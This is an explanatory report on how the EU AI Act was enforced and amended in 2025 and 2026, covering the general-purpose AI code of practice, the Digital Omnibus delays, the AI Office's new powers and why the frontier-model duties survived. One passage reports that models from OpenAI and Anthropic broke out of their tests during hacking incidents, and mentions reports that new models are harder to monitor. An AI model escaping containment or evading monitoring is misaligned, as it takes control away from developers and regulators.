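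The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its safety chapter requires developers to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so its objections were to the chapters on copyright and transparency.

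### The Digital Omnibus

By then the Commission had turned towards deregulation. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had blamed excessive rules for part of Europe's economic weakness. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. That July the leaders of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to the rules on both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August.

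A few months later, the Commission gave the companies half of what they wanted. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The part on AI became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
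|---|---|---|
| **Duties on general-purpose models** | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Commission's power to enforce those duties** | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| **Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices** | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| **Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material** | None | December 2026 |

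The Omnibus rolled back nothing that was already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the act. It also gave the Commission's AI Office more power. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office alone now oversees an AI system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model. This includes ChatGPT.

Parliament's full assembly and national ministers both approved the final text in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. Since the 2024 election, the centre-right European People's Party has been able to form a majority either with the Socialists and liberals or with the parties to its right. In November 2025 it joined with the parties to its right to weaken rules on companies' environmental reporting. The Socialists and Greens therefore had little power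 to stop a delay that the centre-right wanted, and good reason to bargain for something in return. The new bans, which were not in the Commission's proposal, may partly result from that bargaining, but they also followed a scandal in January 2026 over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the proposals article by article with Big Tech's lobbying positions and found a close match. They thought the Trump administration and the European far right had helped bring it about. The match is real but hard to interpret, because European manufacturers and banks also wanted the delay. The AI Act's duties on Big Tech's models, which the companies had fought harder than any other part of the Act since 2023, also remained.

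### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on AI companies' goodwill. That spring OpenAI offered it access to a new cyber model, while Anthropic hadn't yet let EU institutions use Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said it would make sure to get access "if needed" once its powers began. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists what the AI Office can now do: demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market.

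The possible fines are modest for companies the size of Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. A fine of 3 per cent of that would be $420 million. Losing access to the European market, even for a few months, could cost more.

The office used its powers quickly but cautiously. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

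In the hacking incidents of that summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Commission officials said that both companies had told them privately beforehand (Foo, 2026). Both accounts may be true if the Commission didn't tell Parliament.

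In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because what they had volunteered was insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, though officially it was still assessing the replies.

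The companies have a serious legal defence, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If it loses that argument, the act will have much the same gap as China's rules, which don't cover a model that only its developer uses.

Staffing is another limit. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Under the median forecast of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, the present safety team would have more than four models per person. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants strict enforcement, therefore thinks the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

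### Why the frontier duties survived

One explanation is that the frontier duties burden hardly anyone in Europe. They mostly affect American companies, whose owners and staff are outside every European leader's coalition. The high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals, employers and machine makers in every member state, all of which can complain to a national government. This fits the theories of Olson and Wilson, and it explains why the companies that wrote in July 2025 later got a delay for high-risk uses but not for models.

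The theory doesn't explain 2023, when the costs would also have fallen mostly on Americans and three of the largest governments still objected. France and Germany, which objected first, may have done so because both hoped at the time to have a frontier developer of their own. Aleph Alpha gave up competing with the largest models in 2024, and Mistral signed the code. The theory fits events better after those changes, although Mistral also signed the letter asking for a delay and didn't get one for its models.

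Another possibility is that Commission officials believe in the duties. Uuk notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, renewed their push for a global AI agreement after the US midterms. Virkkunen told a conference in October that AI must remain under human control. But in February 2025 she had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", and the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so the commitment is selective. An explanation in Allison's terms is that the Commission enforces the model rules itself, while national authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, so it could delay the high-risk rules without losing any power of its own.

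Readiness probably also explains much of why the model rules survived the Omnibus. They had a finished code and were already in force when the Commission proposed it. The high-risk rules weren't ready, because the technical standards were late and, according to Gao, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which national body would be its contact point. Ministers gave their final approval on 29 June, before OpenAI disclosed the first hacking incident, so the incidents can't be why the model rules survived. Alarm about Mythos that spring could have helped.

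American retaliation would make the AI Act's obligations on frontier models expensive for Europeans. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in the summer of 2026, Trump said that the EU would pay "a very big price". Tariffs would hurt German carmakers and French winemakers, who have so far had no reason to care about the AI Act. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic despite objections from these industries, the case that officials' own commitment drives the policy becomes much stronger. Fining Mistral for a similar breach would be stronger evidence still, because no French government would welcome it.
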